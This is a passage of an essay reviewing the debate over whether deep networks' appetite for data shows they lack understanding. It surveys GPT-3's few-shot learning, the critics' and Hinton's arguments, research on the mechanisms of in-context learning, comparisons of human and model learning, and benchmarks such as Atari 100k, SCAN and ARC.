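Larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2, the previous model in the series and over 100 times smaller, mostly lacked the ability to learn from a few examples.

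GPT-3's results on arithmetic gave some support to both sides. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorized many of the answers. It sometimes failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. But its few-shot accuracy on addition fell from 100 percent with two digits to 80 percent with three, about 25 percent with four and about 10 percent with five, even though a rule for carrying works for numbers of any length. People adding in their heads also make more mistakes with longer numbers, but the drop resembles the SCAN networks' poor performance on long commands.

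Even with many examples, GPT-3 also did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implied another. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. None of the models could read words spelled backwards, which a person can do as soon as someone explains the task. That comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-3 received text as tokens that often cover most of a word, so it had no direct access to the letters it had to reverse.

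### Using a word after one definition

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and used the made-up word "schmister" as an example. Brown and colleagues tried a similar task with GPT-3, giving it definitions of made-up words and asking it to use each one in a sentence. They wrote the first sentence themselves as an example. GPT-3 then wrote five more in one continuous run, and they published all five.

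"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. It defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote about a speaker who loved to play one at home. To "screeg" something was to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The spelling is odd and the "at" doesn't quite fit the definition, but GPT-3 had put a verb it had only just encountered into the past tense, whereas the SCAN networks could not combine "jump" with "twice".

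This answers part of Marcus's challenge. GPT-3 could take in a verbal definition and use it, with no training on the new word. But knowing "schmister" involves more than writing a plausible sentence. Someone who knows the word can apply both age limits to a particular person, and so work out that Ana, whose only sister is 22, doesn't have a schmister but did two years ago. In the Gigamuru sentence, only the word "play" depends on the definition, and most of the rest would suit any gift. Brown and colleagues presented the five sentences as a qualitative test, without a score, and none of the tasks had a definite wrong answer.

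### Hinton's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, whose worries about labelled data Marcus had quoted in 2018, came to think that few-shot learning had settled the matter. In MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (Heaven, 2023), he said people had seemed to have "some kind of magic" that let them learn quickly, but "the bottom falls out of that argument" once someone teaches a large language model something new. He thought the human advantage disappears when a person is compared with a pretrained model. WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* likened such a model to a professional physicist, who can take in new experimental findings much faster than a high school student.

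This is the right comparison for a claim about how fast someone picks up a new task, but Hinton gave no measurements in the interview, and GPT-3's scores only partly support him. Brown and colleagues considered one-shot and sometimes zero-shot tests the fairest comparison with people. After one example, GPT-3 removed the stray symbols correctly 45 percent of the time, and most adults would surely do better. However, Hinton was mainly impressed by GPT-4, a later model.

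He also suggested that language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. This is a comparison of knowledge per connection, but the critics were concerned with knowledge per example. A model that has read thousands of times as much as a person could know far more even if it learned much less from each sentence.

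Pretrained models may be able to learn quickly from fine-tuning as well as from examples in the input. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) report that a language model they were fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions seemed to memorize questions after seeing them once. If they are right, a pretrained network can learn something from a single update to its weights, which counts against the idea that learning by changing weights must be slow. But a model that remembers a question may still be unable to answer a similar one.

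### Marcus and Davis's reply

Three months after Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 appeared, the critics Marcus and Davis (2020) published a set of the model's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Marcus and Davis wrote the beginnings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue.

Marcus and Davis concluded from GPT-3's continuations of short stories that it had learned how words relate to other words and nothing about the world. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell whether it is all right, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, it had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.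 GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses, and in their view a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

They expected the objection that GPT-3 often got such problems right in a different wording. When they introduced the juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3, but it is weaker as evidence of what GPT-3 had learned, because GPT-3's task was to continue the text, and a story about someone who can't smell a drink often does end badly. The correct answer is also weak evidence, since a random guess between two options is right half the time.

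Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 these stories without worked examples, so the results don't show how quickly it could learn a new task. They were testing its understanding directly. Their case would be no stronger or weaker if GPT-3 had learned from a single book, so they no longer needed the claim that deep learning needs large datasets.

### How the need for data fell and rose at once

A critic could still point out that GPT-3 managed with a few examples only because it had already been trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues had conceded this. They and Hinton can both be right, because pretraining reduces the number of examples a model needs for a new task by increasing the amount of data it is trained on beforehand.

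Suppose that a network without pretraining needs *N* tokens of data for each task. A pretrained model uses *P* tokens once, in pretraining, and then *n* tokens for each new task. For *K* tasks, the totals are:

without pretraining: *K* × *N*

with pretraining: *P* + *K* × *n*

For GPT-3, *P* is 300 billion tokens, and *n* can't be more than the 2,048 tokens that fit in its input. *N* varies a great deal, but it would be 500,000 for 10,000 examples of 50 tokens each. With these numbers, pretraining reduces the data for one new task by a factor of at least 244. Pretraining lowers the total only if *K* exceeds *P*/(*N* − *n*), which is about 600,000 tasks.

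Hinton's claim is about *n*, while the objection is about *P*, and both quantities exist for people too. By Frank's highest estimate, a twenty-year-old has heard or read about 400 million words. GPT-3's pretraining text came to about 210 billion words, at about 0.7 words per token, which is roughly 525 times as many or more. But GPT-3 and a person each need one definition to use the word "Gigamuru" in a sentence, so *n* is about the same for both. The gap in *P* has since grown, as DeepSeek's V4 models trained on over 100 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

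Hinton's comparison is more even than the critics' Frostbite comparison because it leaves out prior experience on both sides. But it also omits the largest remaining difference, which is how much text the model needed to become a fast learner. Which count matters depends on the question. An engineer with ten examples of a new task cares about *n*, the number of examples, and can reuse someone else's pretraining. A psychologist who wants to know whether children learn as networks do has to explain *P*, the amount of pretraining data.

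### What happened to the five steps

The critics' first premise was that people learn a new task from far fewer examples than a deep network needs. After GPT-3, this was no longer true of all deep networks. It was still true of networks without pretraining and of many tasks on which GPT-3 did badly. GPT-3 also needed far more data in total than a person does, if pretraining is counted.

The second step in the argument is that people learn quickly because they form abstractions, which networks do not. If quick learning is good evidence of abstraction in people, it should now count as some evidence of abstraction in GPT-3. Marcus and Davis would presumably say that GPT-3 learned quickly without abstractions. But if so, quick learning is poor evidence of abstraction, and the critics need another reason to think that abstractions explain the difference between people and networks. They had other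 reasons, such as the transfer tests, but those don't depend on counting examples.

GPT-3 also counts against the third step, that more data will only give a network more cases to match. It learned from ordinary text to unscramble words and to use new ones, though nobody designed it to do either. But OpenAI's eight models differed in size and all trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of more data. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 doesn't isolate that effect either, because they differed in both size and data. Better evidence that data matter comes from the BabyLM challenge, where in-context learning did not develop reliably in models trained on at most 100 million words.

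A defender of the third step can also say that GPT-3 learned nothing new from its examples and only recognized tasks it had already learned. Brown and colleagues left this open. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, says that language models retrieve and reapply small functions they memorized in training. If that is right, pretraining gave GPT-3 a very large stock of cases, and the third step still holds in a modified form.

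Few-shot learning removes one reason for concluding that deep networks lack understanding, but it doesn't directly affect the conclusion. It also doesn't refute the prediction of a limit. If anything, it made a shortage of data easier to imagine, because it reduced the examples needed for each task but depended on ever larger amounts of text.

### How cognitive scientists came to see it

Brenden Lake, who co-wrote both the SCAN study and the paper that called neural networks "notoriously data hungry", later reassessed the argument with four other researchers. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) still treat the need for data as evidence, but they think it shows that language models don't start with human-like priors, which is a narrower claim than that they lack understanding. Given the example "1,2 -> 3", one learner might guess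 that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, while another might guess "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses more of the same characters. Both guesses fit the example, but a learner whose first guesses are usually unlike a person's will need more examples to reach the answer a person would give.

They add that pretraining greatly changes a network's priors. In one of their illustrations, a network trains on many small tasks in which it sees a few pictures and decides which others belong to the same category. If shape always determines the answer, the network will learn to sort new categories by shape, and if colour does, it will learn to sort them by colour. The network's design is the same in both cases, so the failures of untrained networks don't show what priors deep learning has in general.

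This partly vindicates the critics of 2017. Griffiths and colleagues report that newer network designs did not solve the problem by themselves, and that networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. The improvement came from practice on a wide range of tasks, through pretraining or explicit meta-learning. They still see a gap between people and networks in combining familiar parts, but a smaller one than ever.

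Griffiths and colleagues also cite evidence against Marcus and Davis's description of GPT-3 as a system that cuts and pastes text. About 67 percent of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. But Marcus and Davis had already granted that GPT-3's grammar was fluent and had objected to its grasp of meaning. The two papers are closer on meaning, since Griffiths and colleagues say the models' false statements show that their command of new material is less robust in meaning than in grammar.

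Griffiths and colleagues mainly conclude that quick learning and the ability to combine ideas in new ways are no longer good evidence that the human mind works by applying rules to symbols. Psychologists had long treated these abilities as signs of such a mind, but networks with no built-in symbols now show much the same abilities. However, the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all systems of symbols and rules, so they may have taken their abstractions from the people who wrote the text. Networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video from a child's point of view, don't yet have strong abilities of this kind, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network could develop them from a child's experience.

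## Is in-context learning really learning?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned anything new from the examples in its input. A prompt might give three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word. A model that learned French in pretraining needs those examples only to identify the task as translation. But if the prompt gives pairs of numbers that follow a newly invented rule, the model can't have learned the rule in pretraining, so it has to infer it from the pairs.

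If all in-context learning is like the French prompt, the examples only select a skill the model learned in pretraining, and the critics can keep a version of their third step. If models can also work out new rules, pretraining has given them a general way of learning. The term "in-context learning" can cover both cases. *Nested Learning* (2025), for instance, uses it for any ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

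### How examples can change an answer

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe the process as selection. Bayesian inference weighs each possible explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how well it predicts the evidence. Ordinary text usually keeps to one subject and format, such as a biography or a price list, so pretraining rewards a model for working out early which kind it is reading. Given a prompt with examples, the model does the same for the task:

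P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

An experiment from psychology called the number game makes a convenient illustration. Someone thinks of a set of numbers between 1 and 100 and reveals a few of them, and the player judges which other numbers belong. Suppose a learner knows only two possible sets, the 50 even numbers and the six powers of two from 2 to 64, and starts out thinking the even numbers ten times as likely. A particular power of two has a 1 in 6 chance of coming up if the set is the powers of two, and a 1 in 50 chance if it is the even numbers. Each one revealed therefore multiplies the odds in favour of powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3:

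| Numbers revealed | Probability that the set is the powers of two |
|---|---|
| none | 9% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 16, 8 | 87% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 98% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 99.8% |

The learner has found out which of its existing concepts applies, without acquiring a new one, and a few examples were enough because it had only two to choose from. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a more general result of this kind in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. If the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, then under mild assumptions a model with fixed weights can pick up one of those tasks efficiently from examples. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. Xie and colleagues had also tested their account on a small artificial data set, and found that in-context learning depended on the text having such a hidden structure.

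Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), found a simpler mechanism inside transformers. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different places in a text, comparing each position with earlier ones and taking a weighted sum of what they contain. Suppose a text includes the made-up words "dax blick" and later "dax" again. At the first occurrence, one attention unit adds to the "blick" position the information that "dax" came just before it. When "dax" appears again, a unit in a later layer uses that information to locate "blick" and raises the probability that "blick" comes next.

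Olsson and colleagues called this an induction head. It works even if the two words never appeared together in the training data, so it can't be recalling a stored pair, though it only copies. Induction heads form fairly suddenly during training, at the threshold that the BabyLM organisers cited. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) reproduced the sudden change on artificial data. They argue that any model trained to predict text from several different sources has to adapt to its context, and that how well it adapts to a given task depends mathematically on the tasks in its pretraining.

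A third mechanism comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by learning. Shivam Garg and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), trained transformers only on the inputs and outputs of numerical functions. Each sequence used a new linear function, yet the transformers predicted its outputs almost as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how attention could do this. A simplified attention layer can use the examples in the input to carry out one step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training.

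Take the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, with 3 as the new input, and assume that the rule has the form *y* = *wx*. Starting from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives

*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 6. Attention can reach the same answer without ever calculating *w*. It multiplies each example's input by the new input, uses the result to weight that example's output, and adds everything up:

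0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 6

With a step size of 0.1, one layer would predict only 3, but a second layer could take another step and reach 4.5, and a third could reach 5.25. The network's weights contain the procedure for fitting a line but not the rule "multiply by 2", which comes entirely from the prompt.

These transformers were trained only on numerical functions, and researchers still dispute whether language models do anything similar with ordinary text. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) found that transformers coped with mild departures from their training conditions but got much worse at learning in context when the departures were severe.

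The example also shows that selecting and learning are more similar than they look. Fitting a line could also be described as selecting from a list of every possible value of *w*. If the list is long and general enough, picking the right entry is what we usually call learning. So it seems more useful to ask how wide a range of tasks a model can handle, and whether that range extends past the tasks it trained on.

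### Random labels, flipped labels and varied tasks

Sewon Min and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for selection in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They gave GPT-3 and other models worked examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, but chose the labels at random. A model that was learning from the examples how reviews relate to labels should have failed, but accuracy typically fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The examples still helped by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

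A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels instead, so that every good review was labeled negative. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, but large ones followed the examples. One OpenAI model's accuracy, scored by the original labels, fell from 90 percent to 22.5 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was applying the reversed rule most of the time.

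The two results are compatible. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model can fall back on what it learned about reviews in pretraining. With flipped labels, the large models still relied on pretraining to tell which reviews were favourable, but they learned from the prompt that the labels were reversed, which contradicted their pretraining.

Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) showed that the same kind of network can either recall its training tasks or solve new ones of the same kind, depending on how varied its training is. They repeated the line-fitting experiment but limited the number of different functions in the training data. With few functions, the transformer treated every new function as one it had trained on, much like the learner with two sets of numbers. Above a certain number, it solved new functions about as well as the best general method. Lake and Baroni had hoped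 that more varied training might have this effect.

The distribution of pretraining tasks also affects in-context learning. Azizian and Hasan (2025) report in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that pretraining data with many rare and unusual cases help a model select the right task when the prompt looks unfamiliar, but make it generalize worse, especially when data are scarce. In language models, in-context learning is probably more than memorization of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm, as Niu et al. (2025) conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?*.

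### Tasks that leave little to recall

The largest recent test tried to leave the models with nothing to recognize. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, gave four language models nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros or whether one string is the reverse of another. The data consisted mostly of digits and arbitrary symbols, and each prompt contained up to 100 examples. Five percent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95 percent. For five of the tasks, the table compares the four models' best average with the best of three simple learning programs, which had a training set of 2,000 examples:

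| Task | Language models | Examples in the prompt | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 10 | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Follow operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Recognize a reversed string | 61% | 100 | 72% |

Guessing would give about 50 percent. On seven of the nine tasks, the models did best with 50 or 100 examples, which is more than "few-shot" suggests. This was still far fewer than the simple programs had available, although those programs had no pretraining.

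De Wynter also replaced the written instructions with random words. Accuracy started much lower, but with enough examples it came close to that of the normal prompts. The models must have inferred the task from the examples, because the instructions no longer indicated which skill to select. However, accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples. It fell fastest with prompts for step-by-step reasoning, although these were also the most successful prompts on several tasks.

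De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. To count as robust, a learner's error must stay low on inputs from any source, which is a stricter standard than the usual guarantee in learning theory. The simple programs, which nobody doubts can learn, also got worse on unfamiliar inputs in every task but one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that in-context learning is brittle than that it isn't learning. It also used models from 2023 and 2024 and excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects these to do better but to remain brittle.

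### Learning from a book

Learning a language from a textbook is a broader and more natural test of learning than artificial strings. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and almost nothing in it is online. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), gave language models material from a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a measure of how closely a translation matches the correct one, letter by letter. A person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

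This was learning by any ordinary standard, since the models could have learned hardly any Kalamang in pretraining. But Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences. The models gained almost nothing from the explanations of grammar, which take up most of the book, so Marcus's objection about verbal definitions still had some force.

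Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University have since built a much broader test, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 500 documents with information that could not have been in the models' training data, such as the complete legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the documents, one model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The models did worst on tasks where they had to discover a law or pattern in data themselves, solving 11.8 percent on average.

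These scores understate how much the models get right, because each task has 16.6 requirements on average and missing one counts as failure. If mistakes were independent, a model would have to meet 99.4 percent of the requirements to solve nine out of ten typical tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76 percent of the requirements but solved 22.55 percent of the tasks. When it missed only one requirement, it was usually a rule rather than a fact, and the rule was stated in the document, such as an exact warning to print when a number is missing from a sequence.

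Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 first list the rules that a document imposed, and the list covered 94.4 percent of them. Having it answer from this list and then check its answer raised the share of solved tasks to 28.14 percent. GPT-5.1 could evidently find more of the rules than it normally followed. This is the difference between competence and performance that Firestone describes, and it makes the low scores weaker evidence that models cannot learn from a document. But even with the list, GPT-5.1 failed nearly three quarters of the tasks, so overlooked rules cannot fully explain the failures.

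Newer models still have this problem. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, on CL-bench Life, a companion test made of group chats, fitness logs and similar everyday records. The models solved 14.6 percent of the tasks on average. They met 81 percent of the requirements that largely repeated the wording of the final request, but only 67 percent of the others. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. When the user asked two turns later which moves would have been better, all four models answered in notation. On *CLBench-V*, a version with images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

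### People and models on the same task

People might also miss one requirement in sixteen, so scores like these don't show how machines compare with people unless both do the same task. In the number game, people who know only that 16 belongs to the set rate 64 as about 50 percent likely to belong too, according to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023). After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain about the other powers of two, still think 24 is possible, and practically rule out 23.

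Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the game to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They used 255 sets of one to four examples and asked about every number from 1 to 100. After seeing a single number, o1-mini rarely accepted any other. The researchers compared its answers and people's answers with a Bayesian model of the kind described above, on a scale where 0 means identical. People scored 0.36 and o1-mini scored 0.56. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did.

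A simpler model fitted o1-mini better (0.42) and people much worse (0.66). It ignores how plausible each set is beforehand and picks the one that makes the examples most probable. Given only the number 16, it picks the set that contains nothing else, because that set makes 16 certain to come up. People consider such a set unlikely to begin with, but o1-mini behaved as if it didn't. The result supports Griffiths and colleagues' view that language models need more examples where their priors differ from a person's. It does not show that o1-mini was wrong, because the game has no correct answer after one number and "only 16" fits the evidence. Bazigaran and Sohn recommend testing newer models.

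Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave children aged 7 to 9, adults and four AI models letter puzzles such as "If 'ab' changes to 'ac', what should 'gh' change to?" The correct answer is "gi". The puzzles used first the ordinary alphabet, then the Greek one and an invented alphabet of symbols. The University of Amsterdam reports that the children solved 67 percent of the puzzles with symbols, while the models sometimes scored below 20 percent. Stevenson says that even young children understand that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and that the models lack this insight. The models may instead have the concept of order but make mistakes about the positions of symbols they have rarely seen.

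*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compares how people and language models learn an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The study used 72 people and three open models of about 70 billion weights. They learned only how neighbours in the ranking compare, from true-or-false questions such as whether Lincoln is better than Einstein. The models learned in one of the two ways a language model can, either from fine-tuning or from the questions and answers in their input. The test then reversed the sentences and asked about pairs further apart.

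In-context learning was the fastest, passing 90 percent accuracy on the training questions within two rounds, while people needed ten rounds on average and fine-tuning took 35. But people did best on the final test, averaging 90 percent when Einstein ranked above Elvis Presley, as one might expect, and 86 percent when he ranked below. Fine-tuned models averaged 79 and 73 percent, and were at chance on reversed sentences. In-context learning scored in between, but was noticeably worse than people at comparing distant pairs when the ranking was surprising.

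Most of the successful people had turned the separate sentences into a ranked list in their heads without being told to. They scored about 10 points higher than the rest and answered faster. When Han and McClelland put such a list into the prompt, one of the models got almost every question right. It could use the list but had not made one itself, even when the prompt asked it to reason first.

However, Han and McClelland left out the 18 people who had not learned the training questions well enough, so their human scores describe only successful learners. Every model run passed the same threshold. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones that reason at length may well write out the ranking unprompted.

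### Learning that ends with the input

The large difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning in that experiment comes from where each method stores what the model learns. Examples in the input change only the network's activity, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing a text, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned from them. Fine-tuning stores what the model learns in the weights, where it remains available without the examples.

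Learning by fine-tuning is permanent, but it is often narrower than learning in context. Suppose the training data say that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, a film that doesn't exist. Fine-tuning makes the title more likely after the name, but does little to make the name more likely after the title. If the sentence is in the input instead, attention can retrieve it whether the question contains the name or the title, and can combine it with other sentences.

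Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it invented facts either in the input or through fine-tuning. When questions about fictional celebrities reversed the order of name and description, the model got almost none right after fine-tuning but nearly all right with the facts in its input. It was also better at drawing conclusions from statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" when they were in its input.

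The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test. The researchers took facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the key words with nonsense, so that "dogs" became "gruds". Fine-tuned models could now reverse some facts, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. When the only fact in the data about a category was which larger category it belonged to, neither method did well.

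Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two. They gave the model the training facts in its input, had it write out what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than in-context learning. The conclusions contained no new information about the invented world, so the model had improved by drawing more from the data it already had. Hasson's simulated children similarly went over each day's recordings again at night. Some of deep learning's need for data may therefore come from how little ordinary training draws from each sentence.

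Information stored in a model's weights can also override information in its prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives examples from a model fine-tuned on the home towns of mostly invented people. When told that "Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg" and asked where Cxx1h lives, the model answered "Kxxh", presumably the town it had memorized. Without fine-tuning, the same model answered correctly.

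A person who has read a manual can usually still apply it a week later. A language model needs the manual in its input every time, or else needs fine-tuning, which according to Lampinen and colleagues often takes hundreds or thousands of examples to work well. A model can match or even beat people if one counts only the examples needed to pick up a new task, as Hinton did, and the models did so on the training questions about chess. But people still seem to need much less data to learn a task and remember it.

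## Have machines since passed the tests the critics set?

Machines now match or beat people on most of the critics' tests, but often only after a lot of training on similar tasks. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles with this problem in mind, and how to interpret their results is now the most actively debated part of the argument.

### Characters

In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues built a network that compares two images by switching repeatedly between them. On the test of finding an unfamiliar character among 20, its error rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 3.3 percent for Bayesian Program Learning. The researchers had enlarged its training data with altered copies of the characters.

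Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed three years of such work in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), named after their collection of characters, and were only partly satisfied. Many researchers had switched to an easier version of the test, in which the 20 candidates came from different alphabets and so looked less alike. One popular design, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4 percent on the easier version. On the original its error rate was 13.7 percent, no better than that of the ordinary convolutional network of 2015.

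They also pointed out that recognition was only one of the five tasks they had set. The others were to break a character into strokes, draw new examples of it, invent characters that would fit a given alphabet, and invent characters freely. People can do all five with the same knowledge, while most of the new networks did only one. In *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), Victor Boutin and colleagues found that image generators had begun to close the gap with people in drawing variations of a sketch seen once, but the generators' drawings were still less original and less recognizable than people's.

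### Two hours of Atari

The critics' complaint about Frostbite was that DQN needed 924 hours to learn what a professional gamer picked up in two. Researchers responded with a benchmark called Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. They express each result as a share of the human score, after subtracting what random play would earn:

(program − random) / (human − random)

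In Frostbite, where random play earns about 65 points and the professional averaged 4,335, a score of 1,000 would count as 22 percent.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the first program to exceed the human average on this benchmark. It played about as well as DQN did with 500 times as much data. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), reached a mean of 243 percent of the human score. A few games with very high scores raise that mean, but the median was also above the human level, at 129 percent. The program still scored below the professional on Frostbite.

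EfficientZero V2 is better evidence than GPT-3 against the critics' claim that people need far fewer examples than deep networks, because it had no pretraining. It started learning each game with random weights, so its only experience was two hours of play.

EfficientZero V2 also partly supports the critics' view of what was missing. Lake and colleagues had said that a model of the game should make learning faster. The program learns such a model, which predicts where each action will lead and what it will earn, and uses it to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. But the model is built around predicting the score. The researchers didn't test whether the program could switch to a new aim, such as losing on purpose or touching every ice floe once, and that part of the Frostbite challenge still has no result.

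### Commands with new words

Lake and Baroni returned to their own test in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), this time testing people too. Twenty-five volunteers saw 14 examples of an invented language for describing coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles, so "fep" meant "three times". "Zup" appeared only alone, as "jump" had in SCAN, and the volunteers had to work out new phrases such as "zup fep". They got about 81 percent of these right.

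A small transformer did as well as the human volunteers, at about 82 percent. Lake and Baroni had trained it on 100,000 short exercises, each with its own invented language, so it could do well only by working out the meanings from the examples in that exercise. It also made mistakes like the volunteers', but this is less impressive because the researchers had mixed typical human mistakes into its practice answers.

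They used the same method on SCAN, changing the meanings of the verbs from one exercise to the next. The new network got more than 99 percent of the "jump" commands right, whereas the best recurrent network of 2017 had got 1.2 percent. As they had hoped in 2017, more varied training helped. But the new network failed on every command that called for a longer sequence of actions than any in training, a kind of generalization it had not practised.

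A language model had already passed the length test by then. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 examples that showed how to split a command into shorter ones, translate those, and combine the results. The model got 99.7 percent of the long commands right. With ordinary worked examples, including ones that showed step-by-step reasoning, it got about 16 percent. The model could apply the rules to long commands, but the researchers had shown it how to split them up.

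No single system from these studies has every ability the critics asked for, and each success required either extensive related practice or some help from the researchers. Whether that matters depends on whether one is measuring a system's abilities or how it acquired them.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet argued for the second option in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a task, because a developer can raise a program's skill without making it more intelligent. If the task is fixed, enough training data will cover nearly every situation that can come up, and a program that has stored the right answer to each needs no intelligence. The developer can also write part of the solution into the program.

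One of his cases was OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some players who had never faced it found strategies within days that reliably beat it, and the system could not adapt.

He therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula is

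intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with that helps with the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeating an example adds nothing. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. If a short program that handles the training examples also handles every test case, the difficulty is zero, and even perfect skill earns no credit.

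Suppose two systems reach the same skill, 1, on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, so a test of skill alone would rate them equal. Both had priors of 0.1, but the first used 0.1 of experience and the second used 0.9. The first therefore scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

These quantities can't be calculated in practice, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that length. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to control them instead. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is, how to count, and what symmetry looks like. Each puzzle comes with a few examples, and the final test uses unpublished puzzles.

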